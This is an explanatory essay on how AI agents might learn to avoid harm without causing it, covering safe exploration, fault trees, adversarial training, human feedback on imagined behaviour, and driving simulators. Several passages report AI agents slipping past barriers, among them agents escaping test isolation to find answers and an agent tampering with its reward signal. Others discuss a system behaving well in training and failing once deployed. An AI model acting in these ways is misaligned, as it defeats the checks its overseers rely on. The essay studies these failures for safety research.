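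The researchers tested the method on a simulated rover, using real maps of an area of Mars 120 metres long and 70 metres wide. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set its limit at 25 as a safety margin. The area contained a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. The rover explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach and avoided both dangers. One version ignored the need to return and soon got stuck. Another ignored the slope limit, crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move after a while.

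The rover used a smaller margin for error than the theorem requires. To guarantee safety over a whole run with 95% probability, the formula in the proof sets a margin of at least about 90 standard deviations on the first step, if one measurement supplies one unit of information. With a margin that large, the rover would hardly move. The researchers used about 1.4 standard deviations. If the rover's model of the terrain is right, a move at the very edge of what it accepts then has roughly an 8% chance of exceeding 25 degrees. The test is therefore evidence that the method works on this terrain, but it doesn't demonstrate the guarantee.

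*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents whose actions have uncertain results, such as a real rover that may skid. Before accepting a new place, the agent checks that it can get there and back without leaving safe ground, allowing for the places it might slide to. The agent still needs to know the probability of each slide, the threshold and a safe place to start.

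This method depends on a measurement that reveals danger before any damage occurs. Slope works for a rover, which can measure a gentle slope and infer that the next one is probably not a cliff. Like extrapolation from test scores, the method would fail on a tank that shows no sign of strain until it bursts.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

A designer may know a safe way for the agent to act without being able to say which situations are safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy, which designers can obtain from a simulator or old data. The agent tries to improve on this policy, which takes over whenever the agent is about to risk too much.

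Their agent, called SOOPER, receives a reward for doing its task and, separately, a cost for unsafe events such as hitting an obstacle. Designers set a budget for the total cost of each attempt, or episode, counting later costs for less than earlier ones. Before each action, the agent uses its world model to estimate what would happen if it took that action and then followed the safe policy. It adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain:

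pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λ × uncertainty,

added up over the predicted future. The number λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The agent goes ahead only if this figure plus the cost so far is below the budget. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 10 units and the agent has used 3. The model predicts that the proposed action, followed by the safe policy, will use another 4, and the margin for uncertainty adds 2. The total is 9, so the agent goes ahead. In a less familiar place the margin might be 4, bringing the total to 11, and the safe policy would take over. The switch happens before the agent has had any bad experience there.

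The estimate starts from the situation that the proposed action would lead to, because a safe policy may not prevent harm from every starting point. For example, keeping valve B shut is safe if it is already shut, but once B is open and the tank is filling, it may be too late for that policy to prevent harm.

SOOPER does much of its learning inside its world model. An imagined run ends as soon as the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent is credited with a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. The agent therefore has an incentive to find plans that do better without triggering the switch to the safe policy. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, as long as this doesn't trigger the switch. As the model improves, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks, and the agent can do more without the safe policy taking over.

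Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. They also prove that the agent's average regret per episode, measured against the best policy that respects the budget, shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the safe policy really is safe, that the environment changes smoothly at a rate the designers know, and that the true environment always lies within the model's margin of error.

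This guarantee is strong for scrapes and minor collisions but weak for catastrophes. If a rupture counted as 1,000 units and the budget were 10, the guarantee would allow a 1% chance of an immediate rupture in each episode, or a 63% chance of at least one over 100 episodes. Discounting later harm can weaken the guarantee further. If harm at each step counted for 99% as much as harm at the step before, a rupture that was sure to happen 500 steps into an episode would add less than 7 units and fit within the budget. Designers could choose a much smaller budget, but they would have to know roughly how bad the harm was. An agent that must never burst a tank needs limits on particular situations and a way to learn without being reset after each episode, both of which Wendl and colleagues list as problems for future work.

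Wendl and colleagues trained safe policies in simulators that differed from the test environment, such as in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor, and then let several algorithms improve on them. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks, and on each one it did at least as well as any other algorithm that also stayed within budget. It also worked with camera images as input, and when it started from a policy trained only on recorded data.

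They then used it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of its starting policy and kept its average cost within the limit throughout.

In further tests, when imagined runs no longer ended at the switch, the agent kept incurring high costs because it never learned to avoid triggering the switch. When the researchers replaced the safe policy with one that simply braked, the agent stayed within budget but learned more slowly, since it no longer had a fallback from which it could also learn how to do the task.

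In these experiments, SOOPER estimated its uncertainty by training several neural networks and measuring how much their predictions differed. It also learned from data how much harm actions cause. If none of the data contained a rupture, the networks might all predict that opening B would do little harm, and the penalty would be small where it should be large. The theory rules this out by assuming that the model's margin of error is correct. In practice, the safe policy would have to come from somebody who knew about the tank, and even then the agent might abandon that policy because its own estimate of the harm was too low.

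### Accidents that have not happened yet

Engineers have long had to judge the safety of plants that have never had a serious accident. One of their main tools is the fault tree, which starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. People have usually seen the individual failures, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking, even if no one has seen the accident.

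Suppose the tank can rupture only if an interlock, a pressure regulator and a relief valve all fail when needed. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

By the rule of three, engineers who test one barrier 3,000 times without a failure can be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Directly confirming a failure rate of at most one in a billion for the whole system would take 3 billion demands without a failure.

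Now suppose all three barriers run on the same electricity supply, which fails once in 100,000 demands and disables them together. The chance of a rupture becomes about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high. Making each barrier ten times as reliable, or adding a fourth on the same supply, would barely change this figure. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether somebody noticed the shared supply and included it in the tree.

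The most famous use of the method began in 1972, when the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen believed he could calculate the probabilities of countless chains of failures among a reactor's thousands of safety components and add them up, using more powerful computers and a growing record of plant operations.

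His team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree works forwards from an initial failure, branching according to whether each safety system works. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, gives the example of a broken pipe that drains cooling water from the reactor. The team used fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail, based on data about pumps, pipes, valves, and mistakes by operators and maintenance staff.

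The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the project, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Commercial reactors of the kind it examined had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record alone could exclude only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, so the rest of the support for it had to come from the component data and the trees.

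The study gave its probabilities a margin of a factor of five in either direction. It acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every sequence of events that mattered, but judged a serious omission unlikely because its search was systematic. The search had included earthquakes, floods and tornadoes.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study's conclusions. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, objects that the analysis assumed builders had followed every design exactly and that parts did not wear out. Rasmussen's team did analyse reactor vessel failure but judged it too unlikely to affect the total, so WISE overstates when it says the study assumed vessels could not fail.

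The NRC set up an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC's own account, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the executive summary for "soothing tones" that ignored the uncertainty. The Commission accepted these findings. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a later NRC history, agrees that the data were limited and that the summary presented its very low probabilities too confidently.

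In 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. If US reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate implied about a 2% chance of a melt. A rate ten times as high would have made a single melt about eight times as likely. One accident is too few to determine the rate, but it is evidence that the estimate was too low. The study was more accurate about the consequences. It had predicted that the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody in the short term, and Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths.

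In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. The cores of three reactors melted. Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have given a very small probability of so many failing at once, because it would have left out shared causes such as a flood.

Engineers still use the method despite its poor record of estimating total risk. The NRC says this kind of risk assessment plays a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement. Lochbaum notes that plants use the results to decide which components to inspect and test most often. An overlooked accident matters less for that purpose, because it would make the total wrong but might not change most of the component ranking.

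### New routes to the same harm

These methods protect the agent only from what somebody put into the rule, the gauge, the cost or the tree. The wording of a rule can greatly change what it covers. Suppose the engineer's rule is "never open valve B", and a bypass pipe lets valve D fill the same tank. A shield that enforced the rule would let the agent open D and burst the tank. The rule "the tank never exceeds 5 bar" covers B, D and any other way pressure can build up, provided the shield's model of the plant includes them. But it does not cover heat, which might weaken the tank until it burst at 4 bar.

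A rule about outcomes is therefore usually safer than a rule about actions, but it requires more knowledge. The shield needs no information about the plant to forbid opening B, but to limit the pressure in the tank, it needs a working gauge and correct information about which pipes lead there. If the engineer is unsure about the pipes, she could enforce both rules and accept that the agent will lose some harmless uses of B.

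An agent that learns may also find the gap in a rule more often than chance would suggest, because its training can favour whatever gets past a barrier. A pump, by contrast, is no more likely to fail when failing would bring a reward. The Road Runner agent found a corner where the Blocker no longer stopped it from dying to earn points, and OpenAI's agents got past the isolation around their test to look for answers.

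Combining several safety checks can offer less protection than their measured miss rates suggest if an agent learns which commands get through. Suppose engineers test three software checks on randomly chosen dangerous commands and find that each misses one in 1,000. If the misses were independent, one dangerous command in a billion would pass all three. But an agent that earned more reward whenever such a command got through could learn to use it every time, and the checks would no longer stop the agent.

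## Can harm be learned from simulated events?

An engineer who could not list every danger in advance might still recognise one when she saw it. For example, she could read an invented log in which the agent opens valve B and the tank bursts, and immediately judge the outcome a disaster. No real tank would have to be damaged, and she could make the judgement before anyone switched the agent on. With enough of these judgements, an agent might learn to avoid disasters without first causing them.

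### A judge for events that never happened

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a model of learning that can use simulated events. An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developers have a judge who can say whether any transcript is catastrophic. The judge can also assess made-up transcripts, so training can start before the agent encounters the real environment.

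Once the agent is at work, it can't consult the judge because there is no time to review each action. A single real catastrophe counts as complete failure. Christiano measures a method by its probability of catastrophe and the total reward it earns if none occurs.

The judge marks a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. Christiano also assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does.

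A commenter on the proposal objected that this last assumption is strong. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the judge looks only at outcomes, then in some environments the tank bursts whatever the agent does, for example because of an earthquake. No policy is safe in all of these environments, so the agent has nothing to learn. The commenter suggested either limiting what the environment can do or having the judge consider the agent's actions as well as the outcome.

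Limiting the environment and judging the agent's decisions both depend on somebody's knowledge of the plant. Designers might leave out the pipe from valve B to the tank, and the agent would then train only in worlds where B is harmless. Under Christiano's first condition, a judge has to decide whether opening B was a terrible decision. A judge who didn't know about the tank might call the rupture bad luck, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

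### An opponent in place of a search

If the developers could consult the judge without limit, the training method would be simple. Before each real episode, they would run the agent in every possible environment. If any run ended in catastrophe, they would add its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. Christiano argues that a competent learner would need only a limited number of these transcripts, roughly as many as it takes to learn the best policy that avoids catastrophe.

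Searching every possible sequence of readings is infeasible. If the plant had a single gauge with ten possible readings, an episode of 20 steps could produce 10^20 different sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years, and each extra step would multiply that time by ten.

Christiano therefore considers replacing the search with an adversary, a second learning system that acts as the environment. The agent chooses actions, the adversary chooses what the agent observes, and the adversary wins if the judge calls the resulting transcript catastrophic. The adversary receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and each win gives the agent a new example to learn from. After the adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that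 a system handles badly and train it on them.

The hope is that if a skilled adversary couldn't cause a catastrophe, an environment can't either. But even if the adversary always played the same way, 300 losses in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that its chance of winning the next game is below about 1%, by the rule of three. The record would also provide little evidence about situations the adversary never thought to create. Christiano himself saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work without other techniques.

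### Asking people about imagined behaviour

An adversary that can generate any observation may waste time on impossible ones. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses a learned world model to keep the generated observations realistic. Its method, ReQueST, trains a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would score each situation.

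ReQueST first trains a world model on records of behaviour in the environment. It then uses the world model to generate imaginary sequences of events, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from these labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. An agent acts in the real environment only after this training. It plans by simulating different sequences of actions and choosing the one that the reward model scores highest.

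Random imaginary sequences would waste the person's time, so ReQueST looks for four informative kinds. One kind makes several copies of the reward model disagree as much as possible. Another gets the highest predicted reward, which lets the person catch bad behaviour that the reward model has mistaken for good. The third gets the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the fourth differs as much as possible from anything the person has already labelled. For each kind, the program searches for the sequence with the highest value of

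usefulness + λ × log(probability of the sequence under the world model).

The number λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. When λ is zero, the program may generate events that are impossible under the world model, such as a sudden jump across the map. A high λ keeps the sequence close to the world model's predictions.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple map with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite one. In training, the agent started beside the goal, so it rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started on the trap's side and had to get round it. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe position as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing video game,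 where leaving the road counted as unsafe.

In these tests, a program that knew the right answers stood in for people and supplied all the labels, so the results don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes. The researchers also designed the map so that only unrealistic proposals could reveal the trap, and λ = 0 was the setting that worked there. In the racing game, the most realistic setting worked best. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) acknowledges that the method depends on a world model, which can be hard to get in visually complex environments.

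### Apples beside a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST in a more complex setting, with real people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a low-resolution camera and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

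Twenty contractors, told to avoid the danger, explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and the researchers trained the world model on the recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours watching short imaginary clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well things were going at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training. Contractors caused all of these falls by making mistakes while they explored, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

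A second version of the arena tested for tampering. The distance between two blocks in the arena determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, so it hardly ate any apples. ReQueST's agent, which takes its reward from people's judgements, was the only one that could do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

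These results are more convincing than the earlier ones because real people supplied all the data. But the arena was still a computer game, and Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much data a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need. Some tasks would also need experts to record the data. Twenty contractors can learn to walk around an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter safely.

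### Showing a harm that nobody recorded

If ReQueST's world model learns only from safe behaviour, it has no examples of harm, so it is unclear how the model could show a person anything harmful.

On Reddy and colleagues' map, a situation is only a position described by two numbers, so the program could propose a point inside the trap even though its world model had no information about the trap. The simulated user's label supplied that information. In general, a model can combine familiar parts into something new, and a person can recognise the combination as dangerous.

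The same paper also gives reason not to generalise this result too far. In another test, ReQueST had to learn to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, although its training environment contained only 5 to 9. It did much better than a method that could get feedback only on digits from that environment. But the researchers had trained ReQueST's image generator on all ten digits, including the five missing from the environment. In the other tests, the world model's data came from random behaviour, which may have included unsafe events. Reddy and colleagues point out that many later tasks could benefit from the same events. That would be a reasonable justification for letting a car leave a virtual road, but it would not help with the tank.

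Rahtz and colleagues tested this directly by deleting every recording that contained a fall, training a new world model on the rest and having contractors judge a new set of clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, probably because the contractors had given low scores to places near the edge, and an agent that stays away from the edge can't fall. The world model only had to show a situation that people would recognise as leading to a fall.

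Learning from simulated events works when people can see the danger coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot opens its grip, so there is no intermediate stage for anyone to label. Training on plastic cups might help, if the model applies what it learns about dropping them to porcelain. The robot might also stay safe by sticking to behaviour that people had scored highly, but that would fail when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the blocks did in the arena.

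Valve B could be either kind of case. If opening it slowly made the pressure climb on a gauge, the engineer could mark the rising pressure as bad, and the agent would learn to stop early. If there were no warning before the tank burst, she would have nothing to mark. She could still label an invented picture of a burst tank as a catastrophe. The agent would then learn how bad a burst tank is, but not that opening B would cause one. The world model would have to predict that, and a model trained only while B was shut would have no basis for doing so.

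### Stories without injuries

Harmful events are much easier to invent in text, because anyone can write one down. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research used stories to test adversarial training in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any new sentence in which a character was injured. The researchers treated any fictional injury that the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

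The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that they hoped the classifier would miss. In the second, the language model GPT-3 rephrased those examples in several ways. For the third, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would make it less likely to flag the text. After each round, they trained the classifier on the new examples.

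The table shows the result, measured as the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, whether or not they had the tool. But a single contractor could still defeat the final classifier in less than an hour. The failures contractors found also became milder. One researcher judged that the worst failure in a sample for the final classifier was a passage where a character in the afterlife saw her father smiling at her, which only implied an earlier death. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, however, they found more blatant injuries,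 partly because they searched in different ways. The doubled times measure robustness against these contractors and techniques, and the result might have been different with a better attacker.

For ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. In a test set of about 100,000 examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any sentence they scored above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless examples. Readers found the accepted sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones, because the first model could keep writing until one passed. An agent that controls a plant can't always discard a quarter of its safe actions and try again.

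Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes the original aim as a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with that aim.

Ziegler and colleagues could not tell whether their best classifier was better than their worst, because the best missed two examples in the test set and the worst missed three. They asked for better ways to measure very low failure rates. Later methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, such as importance sampling, partly meet that need. Schwarzer and Niekum have also trained models on their riskiest cases in a way that made failures both rarer and easier to forecast.

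Larger models have not removed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues expected a bigger classifier to make fewer mistakes but not to change their situation much. Llama-3.1-8B is about 26 times the size of their classifier and was safety-trained, yet it still gave harmful answers in the repeated tests by Angell and colleagues.

### Virtual traffic

The main practical use of simulated harm is in self-driving cars. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a way to make virtual traffic much more dangerous while still accounting for how dangerous real traffic is.

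In the researchers' simulator, most of the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. A neural network learns when these moves will be most informative. The researchers then use importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

One test car crashed about once in 310 runs in the hostile traffic, compared with once in 6.3 million in the simulated normal traffic. Each crash in the hostile traffic therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. The weighted crash rate agreed with the rate in normal traffic, both overall and for each type of crash. Reaching a fixed level of precision took about 91,000 runs on average in the hostile traffic, and would have taken 190 million in normal traffic.

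The neural network could learn this only because the researchers removed most of its data. Ordinary driving adds mostly noise, so they deleted every moment without a near-term risk of a crash and joined the remaining ones. In an experiment where the network had to make the car crash as often as possible, this eliminated 99.3% of time steps. A network trained on the full data made no progress on the same task.

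Researchers also tested a real car on two closed tracks in Michigan, feeding its software data on virtual vehicles as if they were on the road. The car could collide with these vehicles repeatedly without being damaged. On the highway track, the researchers reached their target precision after about 156 runs, compared with an estimated 25 million in normal traffic. On the urban track, they needed 117 runs instead of 21 million.

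### Elephants and tornadoes

Hostile traffic rearranges things drivers already do, but Waymo (2026) has announced a simulator that generates events its cars have never encountered. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to also produce lidar data, the distance measurements its cars make with lasers.

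Engineers can type a description of the scene they want, move the other road users, or change what the car does. They can replay a recorded drive to test whether the car could have safely gone ahead where it gave way. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant in the road and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed on the same drive.

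A model can also show a harm that is missing from the agent's own data by learning from other people's videos, such as recordings of floods and tornadoes. This should work best for harms that are rare for any one company but common enough worldwide that somebody has filmed them. A harm that nobody has observed would be missing from the videos too.

Video also records how something looks more reliably than how it would interact with a car. The model has to infer from flat images how an elephant would reflect laser light, and perhaps how it would react to a car braking two metres away. It might generate an elephant that looks convincing but behaves wrongly, and a car trained in that simulation could learn the wrong response.

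### Checking a simulator against real crashes

Neither simulator comes with evidence that its crashes match real ones. Feng and colleagues check their hostile traffic against normal traffic, but the normal traffic is also simulated, based on records of real driving. The agreement shows that the fast method, using hostile traffic, gives the same answer as the slow one, using normal traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the simulated ones, both methods would underestimate the frequency of that kind of crash by a factor of ten and still agree.

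Tests in normal and hostile simulated traffic would also miss the same causes of crashes. Feng and colleagues mainly simulate moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and say that other conditions, such as weather, could be added with more data. Until someone adds ice to the simulator, neither kind of traffic will include a crash on ice. The track tests don't solve this problem, because the car and the road were real but the traffic came from the simulator.

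Waymo says simulation prepares its cars for rare events, but the announcement of its new model gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with real crashes. Its cars did well in Kusano and colleagues' comparison with human drivers, but that study predates the announcement and does not show how much simulated practice contributed to the result.

A proper check of the simulator would compare the crash rates it predicts with actual crash rates. This is easiest for minor collisions because they are more common. Deaths are so rare that the same check would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Accuracy on minor collisions would lend some support to the simulator's other predictions, but a fatal crash may involve a fire or a submerged car, and minor collisions reveal little about either. If a harm has never happened, there is nothing to compare the simulation with.

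### What the simulator leaves out

Suppose a simulator of the plant shows the flow through valve B correctly but omits the pipe from B to the tank. The agent could open B a million times in the simulator without an accident. Because every run would have the same omission, a million runs would provide no more information about the tank than one. They might even do harm if the agent or its designers counted them as a million safe openings.

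An adversary that could only choose events the simulator allows would not find the rupture either. If it could also add pipes between any two parts of the plant, it would find the pipe from B to the tank, along with thousands of pipes that don't exist. An agent that had to be safe against all of them might never open anything. An engineer who knows the plant would again have to decide which pipes are plausible.

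If the simulator lacks a mechanism, a person judging the results can't make up for it, because she sees only what the simulator shows. If it showed liquid running harmlessly through B, she would probably label the scene as good. Rahtz and colleagues make the related point that future AI systems might find ways of tampering that people can't recognise as harmful even while watching.

### Errors that a learner exploits

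An agent that plans with a world model looks for the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to find plans whose results the model overestimates. Rahtz and colleagues' agent simulated 128 random plans at a time and picked the one with the best predicted result. Suppose all 128 would really end in a fall, and the model had a 1% chance of wrongly predicting that each was safe. If the errors were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one plan looked safe, and the agent would choose it.

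ReQueST has a partial defence, since it chooses to show the person the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. On Reddy and colleagues' map, the other methods learned reward models that rated continuing past the goal as good, because nobody had shown a person what lay beyond it. ReQueST showed the person this behaviour in simulation and used the feedback to correct its reward model before the agent moved. This feedback can't correct the world model, because a person who watches a clip of a safe crossing will approve it even if the real crossing would end in a fall.

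A penalty for uncertainty, like the one in SOOPER, can help unless all the neural networks learned the same mistake from the same faulty simulator.

### Telling practice from reality

An agent may also learn to be safe only in simulation. If every simulated danger had slightly blurred edges, for instance, an agent could learn to avoid only blurred cliffs and walk off a sharp one. Rahtz and colleagues' design reduces this risk for the reward model, which scores only imagined images, both in training and when the agent plans its moves in the arena. The remaining risk is that the imagined images differ from what happens next.

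A more capable system might notice the difference and act on it. Speaking to Filan, Ziegler describes two ways such a system could behave well throughout training and still cause a catastrophe afterwards. It could wait for a clear sign that it was in real use. Adversarial training is partly an attempt to produce such signs in advance, but it can cover only those an attacker can imitate. The system could also fail at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to fail eventually in much wider use.

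Filan suggested that a system could also steer events into a situation its training had never covered and fail only there. Ziegler answered that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, which the people overseeing the system would have to detect. Preventing the failure then depends on those people recognising the first step, even though it looks harmless.

More realistic simulations would be harder for an agent to recognise, but they can also lead it to mistake reality for a simulation, as when Mythos 5 concluded in a 2026 test that the real internet was simulated. An agent that had learned to treat every situation as real would avoid this mistake. To teach it that, developers would have to penalise simulated harm as strictly as real harm, even when causing harm was the quickest way to pass the test.

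### Actions that get out

Learning from simulated failures is safe only while the failures stay in the simulation. In ReQueST, the agent's imagined actions are inputs to a neural network that predicts images, so they have no effect outside the simulation. A story in which a character gets hurt is similarly harmless. In the 2026 hacking tests, however, the agents used real software on real machines, and in several tests they had a working connection to the outside internet.

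Feng and colleagues' test track lies between these cases. The virtual vehicles can't damage the real car, but a real car that swerves to avoid one can still hit a real barrier. Similarly, an agent that practised on the plant's actual controls while a program faked the tank's readings could do harm by opening real valves, even though the pressure it was responding to was imaginary.

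## Does a language model learn about harm by reading about it?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. That text describes explosions, poisonings, frauds and deleted databases that the model had no part in, and what other people learned from them. An engineer who has never seen a tank burst can know from accident reports that tanks burst, and developers have trained language models on far more of these reports than anyone could read in a lifetime.

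Text can therefore provide evidence on a question that the agent's own record can't settle. Suppose the plant agent assigns a 1% probability to the world model in which opening valve B ruptures the tank, and then finds a report of a rupture at a plant with the same layout. If such reports exist for 80% of dangerous layouts and 1% of safe ones, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 45% without anyone opening the valve.

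In training, a language model gets better at predicting text and does not do this calculation. An accident report quotes both the operator who ignored the alarm and the investigator who blamed him. A model that predicts the report well can write either part, so its skill at prediction does not determine which person it would act like.

### Knowing, foreseeing, causing and avoiding

"Learning about harm" can mean four things. A model may learn to recognise harm in a description, for instance by calling a burst tank a disaster. It may learn to predict harm, working out from a description of the plant that opening B will burst the tank. It may become able to cause harm, for instance by finding the commands that get past the interlock and open B. Or it may become inclined to avoid harm, leaving B shut even when opening it would earn a reward.

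Foresight and the inclination to avoid harm can exist separately. A saboteur recognises the harm, foresees it and can cause it, but is not inclined to avoid it, while a nervous trainee may leave B alone without being able to predict anything about it. Foresight is harder to separate from the ability to cause harm, because knowing that B will burst the tank at 8 bar is most of what somebody needs to burst it on purpose. A developer who removes training text to make a model less able to do harm may therefore also make it less able to foresee harm.

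### Adding abusive text

Developers commonly filter abusive text out of training data because they reasonably assume that a model imitates what it was trained on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained copies of a small model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture. An automatic scorer then rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections.

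Adding more 4chan text, up to a share of 20%, made the models more toxic. The researchers then steered the models. They trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using only a model's internal activity. They picked the 30 components where the classifiers worked best and shifted the activity in those components away from the toxic direction as the model wrote.

The table shows the scores on one collection of prompts, ToxiGen. The figures in brackets measure how badly each model predicted ordinary web text, so a higher figure means more damage to its general ability.

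| Steering | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The model trained on some 4chan text was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability. Its lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with the largest loss of general ability.

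The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. The pattern was similar for a common training method that teaches a model to prefer better-rated answers. With that method, the toxicity score fell from 38.9 with clean text to 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. The 4chan text helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on good examples. There, the score fell only from 39.3 to 37.5 at best.

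Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those ideas too. In a tiny artificial network, they found that a feature overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew. The models trained on 4chan text were also better at detecting toxic writing, but they were more inclined to produce it until somebody used that improved detection to correct them.

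The evidence that exposure protects against deliberate attack is weaker. The researchers attacked strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to extract harmful replies. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model with 10% 4chan text in its training data. With so few prompts, chance could plausibly explain that difference.

### Rewriting harmful text

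Developers could also keep the subject of a harmful text and change how the text treats it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For example, a page about souvenir postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why people did such things.

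They rewrote the most harmful pages as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons in the style of ordinary web articles. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. When a model trained this way writes, a program can look one token ahead and discard the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

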